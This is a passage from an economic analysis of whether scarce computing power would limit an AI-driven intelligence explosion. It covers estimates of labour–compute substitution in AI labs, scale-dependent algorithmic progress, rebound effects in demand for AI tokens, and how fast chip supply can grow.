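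Davidson was unsure where the tenfold limit came from, but a simple calculation gives something close to it. If the return to research is 1, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and research effort can never exceed five times its starting level, then a fivefold improvement in efficiency makes ideas so much harder to find that progress returns to its original pace. With the higher return of 2.1 discussed earlier, efficiency could improve about thirtyfold before that happened. The limit therefore depends on the return to research as well as on the elasticity.

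Manufacturing is also only one source of estimates. Davidson reports that economists' values for $\rho$ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. Unlimited labour would less than double the pace of research at the bottom of that range and multiply it by about 100 at the top.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is probably higher than most of these estimates. One of his objections is that the studies typically observe a ratio of labour to capital that varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many powers of ten. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.7, but it does not show that the true value is higher.

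He also points out that the studies measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median guess was a factor of six, which is already above the ceiling of 5.0, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

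The compute needed for each experiment can also fall. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The amount of research labour doubles too, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. When both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them, so a fixed stock of chips no longer caps research effort. AI researchers could also learn more from each experiment by designing it better, running it at a smaller scale or stopping it early.

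Another reply is that laboratories would reorganise. Davidson cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones about why labour and capital seem easier to substitute for each other in the long run. Firms that suddenly have more labour cannot use it well at first, but over time they invent production methods that suit the new mix. This takes years in factories, but Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

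He gives most weight to the argument that there are several routes to better AI, and laboratories need only one that compute does not block. They might improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have models generate training data for their successors. He also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low, because he thinks a laboratory with trillions of superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold. He concludes that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity of at least 0.83. Compute would then hardly matter early on but could slow the explosion severely after a few powers of ten.

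He is still cautious about the outcome, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is actual training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The best rejoinder is that small experiments may not show what works at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests of its own. The team found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances.

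If useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, more efficient algorithms do not let researchers run more of them. An experiment that uses 1 percent as much compute as a frontier training run still uses 1 percent as much after both become twice as efficient.

Davidson replies that if this argument were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a strong point if the measured progress came from research, but the scale experiments discussed below suggest that some of it may have come from the growth in training runs.

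The two sides are closer on the probabilities than their arguments suggest. Epoch AI's article leans towards strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year, which is within Davidson's range. Forethought's simulations later in 2025 gave a higher figure, about 60 percent, but for a milder event in which more than three years of AI progress happen in less than one.

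### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the guesses based on manufacturing with an estimate for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for each year from 2014 to 2024 in which the laboratory existed and data were available. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year.

They assumed that laboratories choose the cheapest mix of researchers and research compute for a given amount of research. A laboratory then responds to prices according to

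$$\ln\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}} = \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}} + \text{constant}.$$

If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 40 percent more compute per researcher and spends a smaller share of its budget on compute. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much compute per researcher, and the share rises. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate the elasticity from how much compute per researcher had changed as relative prices changed.

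They ran the regression in two versions. The raw-compute version uses the equation as it stands. The frontier-experiments version assumes that what researchers need is a certain number of experiments near the size of the largest models. It divides research compute by training compute to count those experiments, and so adds the laboratory's training compute to the regression. The results were opposite:

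| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that labour can replace compute quite easily. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier experiments. The paper describes the results of its robustness checks as qualitatively similar. That is a little generous for the raw-compute version with adjusted prices, where the elasticity is 0.89. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on how much extra labour can raise research effort when compute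 is fixed, although with equal weights this ceiling would be very high, at about 325 times the original effort.

The same history supports both answers because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier models grew. Laboratories bought so much more compute per employee that wages became a smaller share of their costs. If the input is compute, they shifted spending towards it as it got cheaper, which suggests that compute and researchers substitute easily for each other. But if the input is frontier-sized experiments, each one used far more compute than before and so became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

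Whitfill and Wu work out when the software loop would accelerate, given an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when $\lambda$, the response of discovery to research effort, is greater than $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the elasticity is exactly 1, $\lambda$ multiplied by labour's weight has to be greater than $\beta$. If it is below 1, progress accelerates only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

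The authors do not claim to know which version is right. The raw-compute version uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimated elasticity, and the estimate changed completely. They also warn that the sample is small, covering four companies over a few years, that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation, and that the model treats all researchers as equally good. Some wages came from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research.

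The data on research compute are the weakest. The only source was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and both estimates apply this ratio to every laboratory and year. If the true ratio was constant, getting its value wrong would not matter, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worst for the frontier-experiments version, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. If that were true and the elasticity were zero, the laboratories would have had no use for additional researchers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. The estimate near zero is therefore hard to take literally, although the idea behind it may still be right.

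### What later research has done with the estimates

Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive. For them, the main unresolved question is whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs get bigger. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, using AI labour instead of human labour if it is cheaper. A survey would be cheaper than this experiment, and could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both inputs helped far more than doubling either one alone, the inputs would be poor substitutes for each other.

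Modellers still have to choose a value for the elasticity of substitution between compute and scientists. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a value of 1 in its economic model and then tested alternatives. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and cites the wide spread in Whitfill and Wu's results. Progress accelerates in 49 percent of his simulations, which might look like evidence that poor substitution is no obstacle.

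The 49 percent does not account for bottlenecks in experimental and training compute, which Tadepalli explicitly leaves out of his model. In the model, tasks that only humans can do hold back AI labour, and AI gradually takes over those tasks. With his central inputs, this happens fast enough that his measure of capability returns would still be about 1.35, above the required 1, even at an elasticity of zero. But an experiment still needs chips even when AI is able to do it.

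Scarce compute can also weaken the loop without imposing a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill consider an elasticity of exactly 1, with two thirds of the weight on compute. If labour rises by 10 percent and compute stays fixed, research effort rises by a third as much as it would if both inputs grew by 10 percent. This cuts the effective return to research about threefold. Their central estimate of the return for language models, which Tadepalli lists as 1.89, would fall to about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The weight on compute can therefore matter as much as whether the elasticity is above or below 1, which is the focus of much of the debate.

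### Gains that appear only at scale

Even if AI researchers could find better algorithms with very few experiments, those algorithms might need large training runs to be useful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. With estimates from other studies added, the total was still less than 100-fold at small scale.

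The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold advantage for an early form of the Transformer. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a factor of 3.7.

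In total, they could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both of which help more in larger training runs. The measured gains from a few discoveries therefore kept growing as companies bought more compute, and earlier researchers could easily have mistaken that growth for a steady supply of new ideas.

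The toy formula $C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$ from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose researchers have already found an algorithm with an efficiency $A$ of 400, but training compute $T$ is only 100. Capabilities $C$ are then 100 × 100 = 10,000. They rise to 40,000 when training compute doubles to 200, and to 160,000 when it doubles again to 400. With an old algorithm whose efficiency is 1, the same increase in compute would have raised capabilities from 100 to 400. The new algorithm's advantage therefore grows from 100-fold to 400-fold without any new discoveries.

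If training compute then stopped growing at 400, capabilities would stay at 160,000 even if AI researchers doubled efficiency again, and the software loop would stall as in the earlier example.

Reality is surely less extreme, because some improvements help at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives projections from the same research for 2017 to 2025. In these projections, efficiency doubled about every 7 months when training compute grew as it did historically, and about every 13 months when compute was held at $10^{18}$ operations, far below today's frontier. Even this slower progress came almost entirely from the Transformer.

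Scale may also affect which innovations researchers discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that would transform a large model may look unimpressive in a small test, so a laboratory short of compute could overlook it. Similarly, Forethought argues that if someone invented the Transformer only now, even a poor version would beat an LSTM so clearly in a large run that finding it would take little skill.

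These results depend on extrapolating across four to five powers of ten. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the authors acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. In the variations they tried, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling still accounted for most of the gain. But the study measures only the first stage of training and includes no experiments on data. Epoch AI's article argues that better data may explain much of recent software progress, and notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That improvement is hard to reconcile with anything as strict as the toy formula.

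Forethought also explains why scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new algorithms possible, past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to how much there is to find at larger ones. An explosion that began after another large expansion of compute might have many more improvements available to it. This is possible, but someone would first have to buy that compute, so the software loop would again depend on the market.

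### Whether scarcity redirects research

A compute shortage also gives laboratories more reason to look for algorithms that use less compute. Economists call this kind of response to an expensive input induced or directed technical change. Suppose an algorithm would save a laboratory \$100 million of compute a year and cost \$50 million to develop, two thirds of it for compute to run experiments. If the price of compute doubles and the laboratory's needs stay the same, the annual saving rises to \$200 million, while the development cost rises to only about \$83 million. The research is now a better investment, although the higher cost of experiments offsets part of the gain.

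Scarcity might lead laboratories to develop ways of getting more information from each experiment, as well as the algorithms for smaller training runs mentioned in the previous section. Either would make compute less of a bottleneck than estimates from a period of cheap compute suggest. Davidson expects a similar reorganisation, but driven by abundant AI labour rather than high prices.

Plenty of evidence shows that researchers can save compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls about threefold a year, not counting better hardware. One way to save compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original's abilities and needed only 3 percent as much training compute. But somebody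 has to train the large model first, so distillation helps followers catch up with the frontier more than it helps the frontier advance.

Some methods that suit small budgets also stop working in large training runs. Forethought cites a study that found data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training, helps when compute is limited but becomes harmful with enough compute. A frontier company whose compute stopped growing would still have enormous training runs, so it could not simply adopt the methods academic laboratories use for small ones.

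There is almost no direct evidence on whether scarcity speeds up this kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change among the things they still want to add to their model. Whitfill and Wu's data can't answer the question because they come from a period when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories then had reason to use more compute, and they might respond quite differently to a lasting shortage. The randomised compute budgets that Ho and Whitfill propose would be a better test, provided the experiment lasted long enough for the teams with less compute to change what they work on.

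## How better AI changes the demand for compute

Research that saves compute may not relieve a shortage. A better algorithm lets users do the same tasks with fewer chips, but it also makes AI cheaper, so more tasks become worth doing. If the new tasks need more compute than the algorithm saved, total demand goes up. Economists call the added use a rebound effect, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it raises total use. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

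AI companies already use their models to find such savings. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest GPT-5.6 model, look for computations that its serving software could skip or run in parallel (Willison, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that improved low-level code had cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. The same day, it cut the price of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80 percent (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). The improved code accounts for only a small part of that price cut, so OpenAI must have had other savings or accepted a lower profit margin. OpenAI expected the lower prices to make high-volume work economical, which is an example of the rebound effect.

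### Demand when AI gets more efficient

Let $A$ now be the AI output, such as finished coding tasks, that a user gets from one unit of compute, and let $P$ be the price of that unit. If sellers pass on their costs, a unit of output costs $P/A$. Users then buy $D(P/A)^{-\varepsilon}$ units of output, where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand for AI services and $D$ stands for everything else that affects demand, including what the AI is able to do. Each unit of output needs $1/A$ units of compute, so the demand for compute is

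$$Q = \frac{1}{A}\,D\left(\frac{P}{A}\right)^{-\varepsilon} = D\,P^{-\varepsilon}A^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

Suppose a unit of compute produces ten times as much AI output as before, while the price of compute stays the same. If the price elasticity of demand for AI output is 0.5, users buy 3.2 times as much output but need only 0.32 times as much compute. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 32 times as much output and need 3.2 times as much compute. At an elasticity of 1, the amount of compute they need doesn't change.

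The price of compute would not stay the same, of course. Combining this demand curve with the earlier supply curve, $Q = kP^{\eta}$, gives

$$P = \left(\frac{D\,A^{\varepsilon-1}}{k}\right)^{1/(\eta+\varepsilon)}.$$

After a tenfold efficiency gain, the price and quantity of compute change by these factors:

| Supply elasticity $\eta$ | Price, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Quantity, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Price, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ | Quantity, $\varepsilon = 1.5$ |
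|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

AI output gets cheaper in every row, even where compute gets more expensive. If the price of compute rises 2.2-fold and efficiency tenfold, a unit of output costs 78 percent less. The price of tokens, the units of text in which companies sell AI, can therefore fall while chip rents rise. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses are paying less and less per million tokens. It treats this as a problem for the idea that demand for compute is close to infinite, but token prices alone are weak evidence about the price of compute.

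The elasticity of demand also affects the investment loop. Users spend $D(P/A)^{1-\varepsilon}$ on AI, so if the elasticity is below 1, they spend less as AI gets cheaper. Efficiency gains then make compute cheaper for researchers but leave AI companies with less revenue to buy it. If the elasticity is above 1, efficiency gains increase revenue but also raise the price of compute. Both results assume that suppliers don't expand and $D$ doesn't change.

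But $D$ does change, because AI progress also lets models do work that no earlier model could. Users seem to value this highly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price users paid per token stayed roughly constant, because they kept moving to better models.

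### Estimates of the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues also made one of the few direct estimates of how token use responds to price. Their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run, so several companies often sell the same model at different prices. They compared daily token use across these sellers, using 32,539 observations that each cover one seller, one model and one day.

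With controls for the date and for features such as speed, the elasticity was 0.55. This figure is misleading because better models cost more and attract more users. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between sellers and for each model's popularity on each day gave 1.11, the researchers' preferred estimate. Its standard error is 0.22, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 and includes values on both sides of the threshold.

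Even a precise estimate of this kind would overstate the response of total demand. Suppose one of ten equal sellers cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 11 percent more, but 9 of those 11 points come from other sellers and only 2 are new use. If all ten sellers cut their prices by 10 percent, none takes sales from the others, so total use rises by about 2 percent and the elasticity of total demand is 0.2 instead of 1.1. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheap sellers automatically, which makes users look more sensitive to prices than they are.

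Demirer and colleagues therefore see their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They do not rule out a larger response over several years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

Other studies of language models have similar problems. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, covers 27 weeks up to February 2026. The list price of a single model rarely changes, so Lisk grouped models into 20 products, each containing one company's models in a price and quality tier. He estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 when he assumed the potential market was twice the observed usage, and 1.10 when he assumed it was 1.5 times. Total usage tripled over the period, but his method removes week-to-week growth in total usage, so it cannot show how much of that growth came from lower prices.

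*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, reports that models with 10 percent lower prices had 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That would be a price elasticity of at most 0.07, but the models compared differ in quality, which biases the figure downward.

For most of the period from 27 July to 14 August 2026, a promotion and OpenAI's own price cuts together made Terra, the mid-range GPT-5.6 model, 60 percent cheaper on OpenRouter and Luna 90 percent cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily usage rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.11-fold for Sol, whose price had not yet changed. Relative to Sol, these increases imply price elasticities of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. All three models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so Terra and Luna might have gained users anyway.

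Most of this increase came from customers switching models. The two models' share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent, with about three quarters of the gain coming from OpenAI's competitors and the rest from other OpenAI models. Since their share rose about elevenfold and their usage at most 13.8-fold, total usage on the platform cannot have grown by more than about a third, including growth that would have happened without the discounts. OpenRouter says many customers stayed after the promotion, but OpenAI's own price cuts were still in force then, so this doesn't show that they would have stayed at the old prices.

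Estimates for computing in general are no more conclusive. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three studies of cloud computing, with elasticities of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 for various groups of rented machines in later data, and about 0.5 in another recent setting. Modellers can therefore choose from a wide range of values, and *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) tests 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2.

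### Longer-run evidence

The history of computers suggests that the elasticity of demand can change as a technology matures. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, which suggests an elasticity above 1. After 2000 that share declined, even though computation kept getting cheaper. One explanation is saturation, since a person with a good smartphone has little use for a second one.

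Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this outcome if it can replace human labour. Its test is whether the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is above 1, which is nearly the same as an elasticity of demand above 1 while AI is a small part of the economy. Epoch AI puts spending on computing hardware at about 0.6 percent of GDP, while labour receives about 60 percent of American GDP. If companies moved their entire wage bill to AI, spending on compute could grow about 100-fold. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that AI can do every job and that the money goes to compute instead of to the owners of the models.

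The article also points out that spending on AI compute has grown more than 1,000-fold in the deep learning era, even as algorithms became more efficient. This is good evidence against the prediction that efficient algorithms would reduce the demand for chips, which was common after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply. It is weaker evidence for an elasticity above 1, because models also became far more capable and investors more optimistic.

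Epoch AI gives a second reason for the growth, which is that better algorithms often make large training runs more productive, so laboratories want to do bigger ones. This reason doesn't depend on customers' elasticity, because the demand curve above describes only compute that serves customers. A laboratory might expand its research even when sales are flat.

Cheap AI can also change how people use it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) separates a scale effect from an effect of "architectural intensity" in its account of the Jevons paradox. The spread of AI agents looks something like the second effect, since agents work through a task in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot. Traffic through OpenAI's developer interface rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October 2025 and the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry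 is running out of compute*. A month of discounts would reveal little of this kind of change, because developers have to build the agents first.

### Patel's argument from engineers' salaries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2026 that better AI will make compute much more expensive. If an AI as good as a human software engineer could run on the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, he says, the chip should rent for more than \$250,000 a year at current salaries. That is nearly \$29 an hour, about 15 times the spot price of about \$1.90 (the price for renting a chip immediately, without a long contract).

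The ratio of computing power's value to its cost depends on how much hardware an AI worker needs and what the worker earns. In a later interview with Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to him, Dwarkesh Patel considered a gigawatt of computing power that could run a million AI white-collar workers. At \$100,000 each, they would earn \$100 billion a year. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel estimates that such capacity usually costs \$10 billion to \$15 billion a year, so its value would be seven to ten times its cost. He estimates that Anthropic already earns up to \$50 billion per gigawatt.

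### Tenfold revenue on threefold compute

Dwarkesh Patel supports his argument with a comparison of growth rates. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year, while the compute available to a leading laboratory grows about threefold. He names three ways to reconcile these figures: the laboratories' profit margins can rise, compute can become more expensive, or laboratories can use more of it to serve customers. The relation between them is

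$$\text{revenue} = \frac{\text{compute} \times \text{share serving customers} \times \text{price of compute}}{1 - \text{margin}}.$$

If compute triples and revenue grows tenfold, the other terms together have to contribute a factor of 3.3. Patel thinks Anthropic's margin rose from 40 percent in 2025 to probably over 80 percent in 2026 for Fable, one of its strongest models. At a margin of 80 percent, compute costs would have fallen from 60 to 20 percent of revenue, a factor of 3. He also cites a rise of more than 40 percent in spot prices since February and an increase in the share of compute used to serve customers, from about a quarter at OpenAI in 2024 to perhaps half now. Multiplied together, these changes give a factor of 8.4, far more than the 3.3 required.

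The figures come from different companies and periods, so they are only roughly comparable, but the higher margin alone explains nearly the whole gap. Recent revenue growth is therefore poor evidence that compute has to become expensive. SemiAnalysis' *AI value capture* attributes much of the rise in margins to the falling cost of producing each token. Laboratories have in effect kept part of the efficiency gain instead of passing it on to customers, which also reduces the rebound effect.

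Patel's argument is stronger for the coming year. Another tenfold rise would bring Anthropic's annual revenue to about \$1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the price of compute and the share of compute used to serve customers stayed the same, the margin would have to reach 94 percent, which Patel finds hard to believe. If the price of compute doubled, a margin of 88 percent would be enough. He does not expect laboratories to support that much revenue by using a larger share of their compute for customers, because they want it for training better models.

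The simplest alternative is that revenue will not grow tenfold again, and Patel accepts that it may not. OpenAI's revenue only tripled in a year, which leaves no gap to explain if its compute tripled too. It is also unclear whether power or computing capacity tripled. In the interview, both men measure the laboratories' compute in gigawatts, but Dylan Patel says that new chips do three to five times as much computation per watt as the previous generation. If power tripled, computing capacity grew by more, and part of any increase in the price of a gigawatt would pay for better chips.

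### Why the price might stay below the salary

One AI engineer running on an H100 might well earn an engineer's salary, but millions of them probably would not. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, half of which could run the 10 million extra engineers that Patel considers. If the elasticity of demand for engineering work is $\varepsilon_w$, an $N$-fold increase in the amount of work multiplies its price by $N^{-1/\varepsilon_w}$. With ten times as much engineering and an elasticity of 1.5, the \$250,000 salary falls to \$54,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls to \$2,500, far below the current H100 rent of about \$17,000, and owners would use their chips for something else. The salary would equal the rent at an elasticity of 0.85.

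Patel anticipates this objection and compares it to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not reduce wages in the long run, because more workers also mean more specialisation and innovation. Some of Patel's readers reply that immigrants arrive slowly and spend their wages, while a company can copy an AI worker immediately. The point about spending is less persuasive than the one about speed, because the AI's owners would spend the income instead. Patel concedes that this supply shock may be too big and too fast for the usual finding to hold, and it probably is, at least for the first few years, which matter most for a fast takeoff.

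Competition from open-weight models makes it harder for laboratories to charge what their AI is worth. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones at a given level of measured intelligence, but have mostly attracted less than a third of the tokens on OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025) find that closed models had 80 percent of usage at about six times the price. In Lisk's estimates, a price change shifts about 15 times as much demand between models of the same type as between open and closed ones. Axios reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models have since put OpenAI and Anthropic under more pressure to justify their prices, so this competition may have become stronger. The technology analyst Benedict Evans expects models to become a low-margin commodity and, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, regards the present supply crunch as temporary.

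However, low margins for laboratories would not make chips cheap, because open-weight models need chips too. Dylan Patel says anyone can rent Nvidia hardware, download the weights of the Chinese model Kimi and earn more than the compute usually costs. Every company that does this adds to demand for chips, so open-weight models help keep rents up. They would lower rents only if they did the same work with much less compute and users had little more work to give them.

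Dwarkesh Patel adds that expensive compute would lead customers to favour the best models, through the Alchian–Allen effect. Suppose two models each need one chip-hour for a task, and their developers charge \$1 and \$6 on top of the compute. With compute at \$2 an hour, the better model costs 2.7 times as much as the other. At \$20 an hour, it costs only 1.2 times as much, so more customers choose it. Its developer can then raise its price, but part of the value of AI labour then goes to the developer rather than the chip's owner, which weakens the argument for a 15-fold rise in rents.

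One reader objects that Dylan Patel confuses value with price. Patel says customers have so far kept most of the value that AI creates. He also expects most compute to sell for less than \$20 billion per gigawatt a year at the end of 2027, at most twice today's usual cost, because data centre builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow. Some capacity already sells for much more.

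Physical tasks also limit the value of AI labour. An AI might design a drug in hours, but the company still has to test it on patients, and extra AI researchers do not make a trial much shorter. An H100 can earn an engineer's salary only where intelligence is the bottleneck. Software is the best case, but much of the economy is not like software. Robots could eventually change that, but they would also help build more chips, and Patel expects compute to become cheap again then.

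Patel also predicts that expensive compute will price out trivial uses such as short AI-generated videos. Another reader points out that this doesn't follow, because the compute needed for a fixed quality of output keeps falling. If efficiency tripled every year, the gains would offset even a 15-fold price rise in about two and a half years.

### When AI progress makes compute more expensive

The price equation gives a condition for all of this. Let $g_D$, $g_A$ and $g_k$ be the factors by which $D$, $A$ and $k$ grow in a year. Compute becomes more expensive if

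$$g_D \cdot g_A^{\,\varepsilon-1} > g_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is the growth in the amount of compute suppliers would sell at an unchanged price. Suppose that this supply and efficiency both triple each year. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the price rises only if $D$ grows by more than a factor of 1.7. With an elasticity of 1, $D$ has to more than triple, and with 0.5 it has to grow more than fivefold. Patel makes threefold growth in supply plausible by multiplying the gains from better chips, new factories and production lines taken over from other devices, though he doubts that the gains from taking over production lines can continue for long.

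After excluding switching between models, the short-run estimates suggest an elasticity below 1. If so, efficiency gains alone would lower the price of compute for about a year. The price would rise only if new capabilities or investors' money increased demand fast enough to outweigh those gains. In the long run, the elasticity may well be above 1, but that depends on AI replacing labour in many kinds of work, not only in software.

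Customers might not have enough time to respond to a fast software loop. If AI researchers doubled efficiency every few months, most firms would still be deciding how to use the previous models, and the compute needed to serve them could fall. The laboratories could then move those chips to research. They might also rent more chips, because each one could run more AI researchers than before. How much they would pay depends on the profits they expect from future models. Their demand for research compute could then drive up the price of compute even while the price of AI services collapsed.

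## How fast the supply of compute can grow

Suppliers can respond to higher demand for compute in several ways, some of which take days and others up to five years.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales of AI chips since 2022 and found growth of about 3.3-fold a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), so computing capacity doubles about every seven months. This trend includes the surge of 2023. Growth since 2024 has been slower, with a doubling time of nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

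### From days to years

The table shows roughly how long each response takes to produce working compute. Most of the estimates come from a 2025 Epoch AI article on lead times, the delays between planning a project and using the result.

| Response | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Renting spare chips | Hours to days | Few chips are idle |
| Installing chips already sold | About 3 months | The gain comes only once |
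| Moving wafers from phones to AI | About 7 months | Memory and packaging |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years, up to 3 for the largest | Power and labour |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years | Equipment and permits |
| Adding machines to an existing fab | About 2 years | Floor space and lithography machines |
| Building a new fab | 2–3 years, or 4–5 with permits | Lithography machines |

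A laboratory that needs compute this week has to find chips that nobody else is using. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud provider it knew for a modest cluster in early 2026, but other customers had already taken everything. Owners can still increase their running compute by installing new chips faster. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 4 million were not yet running. Halving the installation time would have added 2 million, or 12 percent of the running stock, but owners can't repeat that gain every year.

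### Taking wafers from phones

The chip production lines with the least spare capacity in 2026 are TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, known as N3. Until recently they mostly made chips for phones and personal computers, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon are now all moving their AI chips to them. Wccftech, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, puts their monthly capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made.

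Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC's N3 fabs to run above 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC is moving some production steps to other fabs. But TSMC has no clean-room space for more machines, and they think this will keep capacity below demand for two years. During that time, AI companies can get more N3 wafers only if other customers get fewer.

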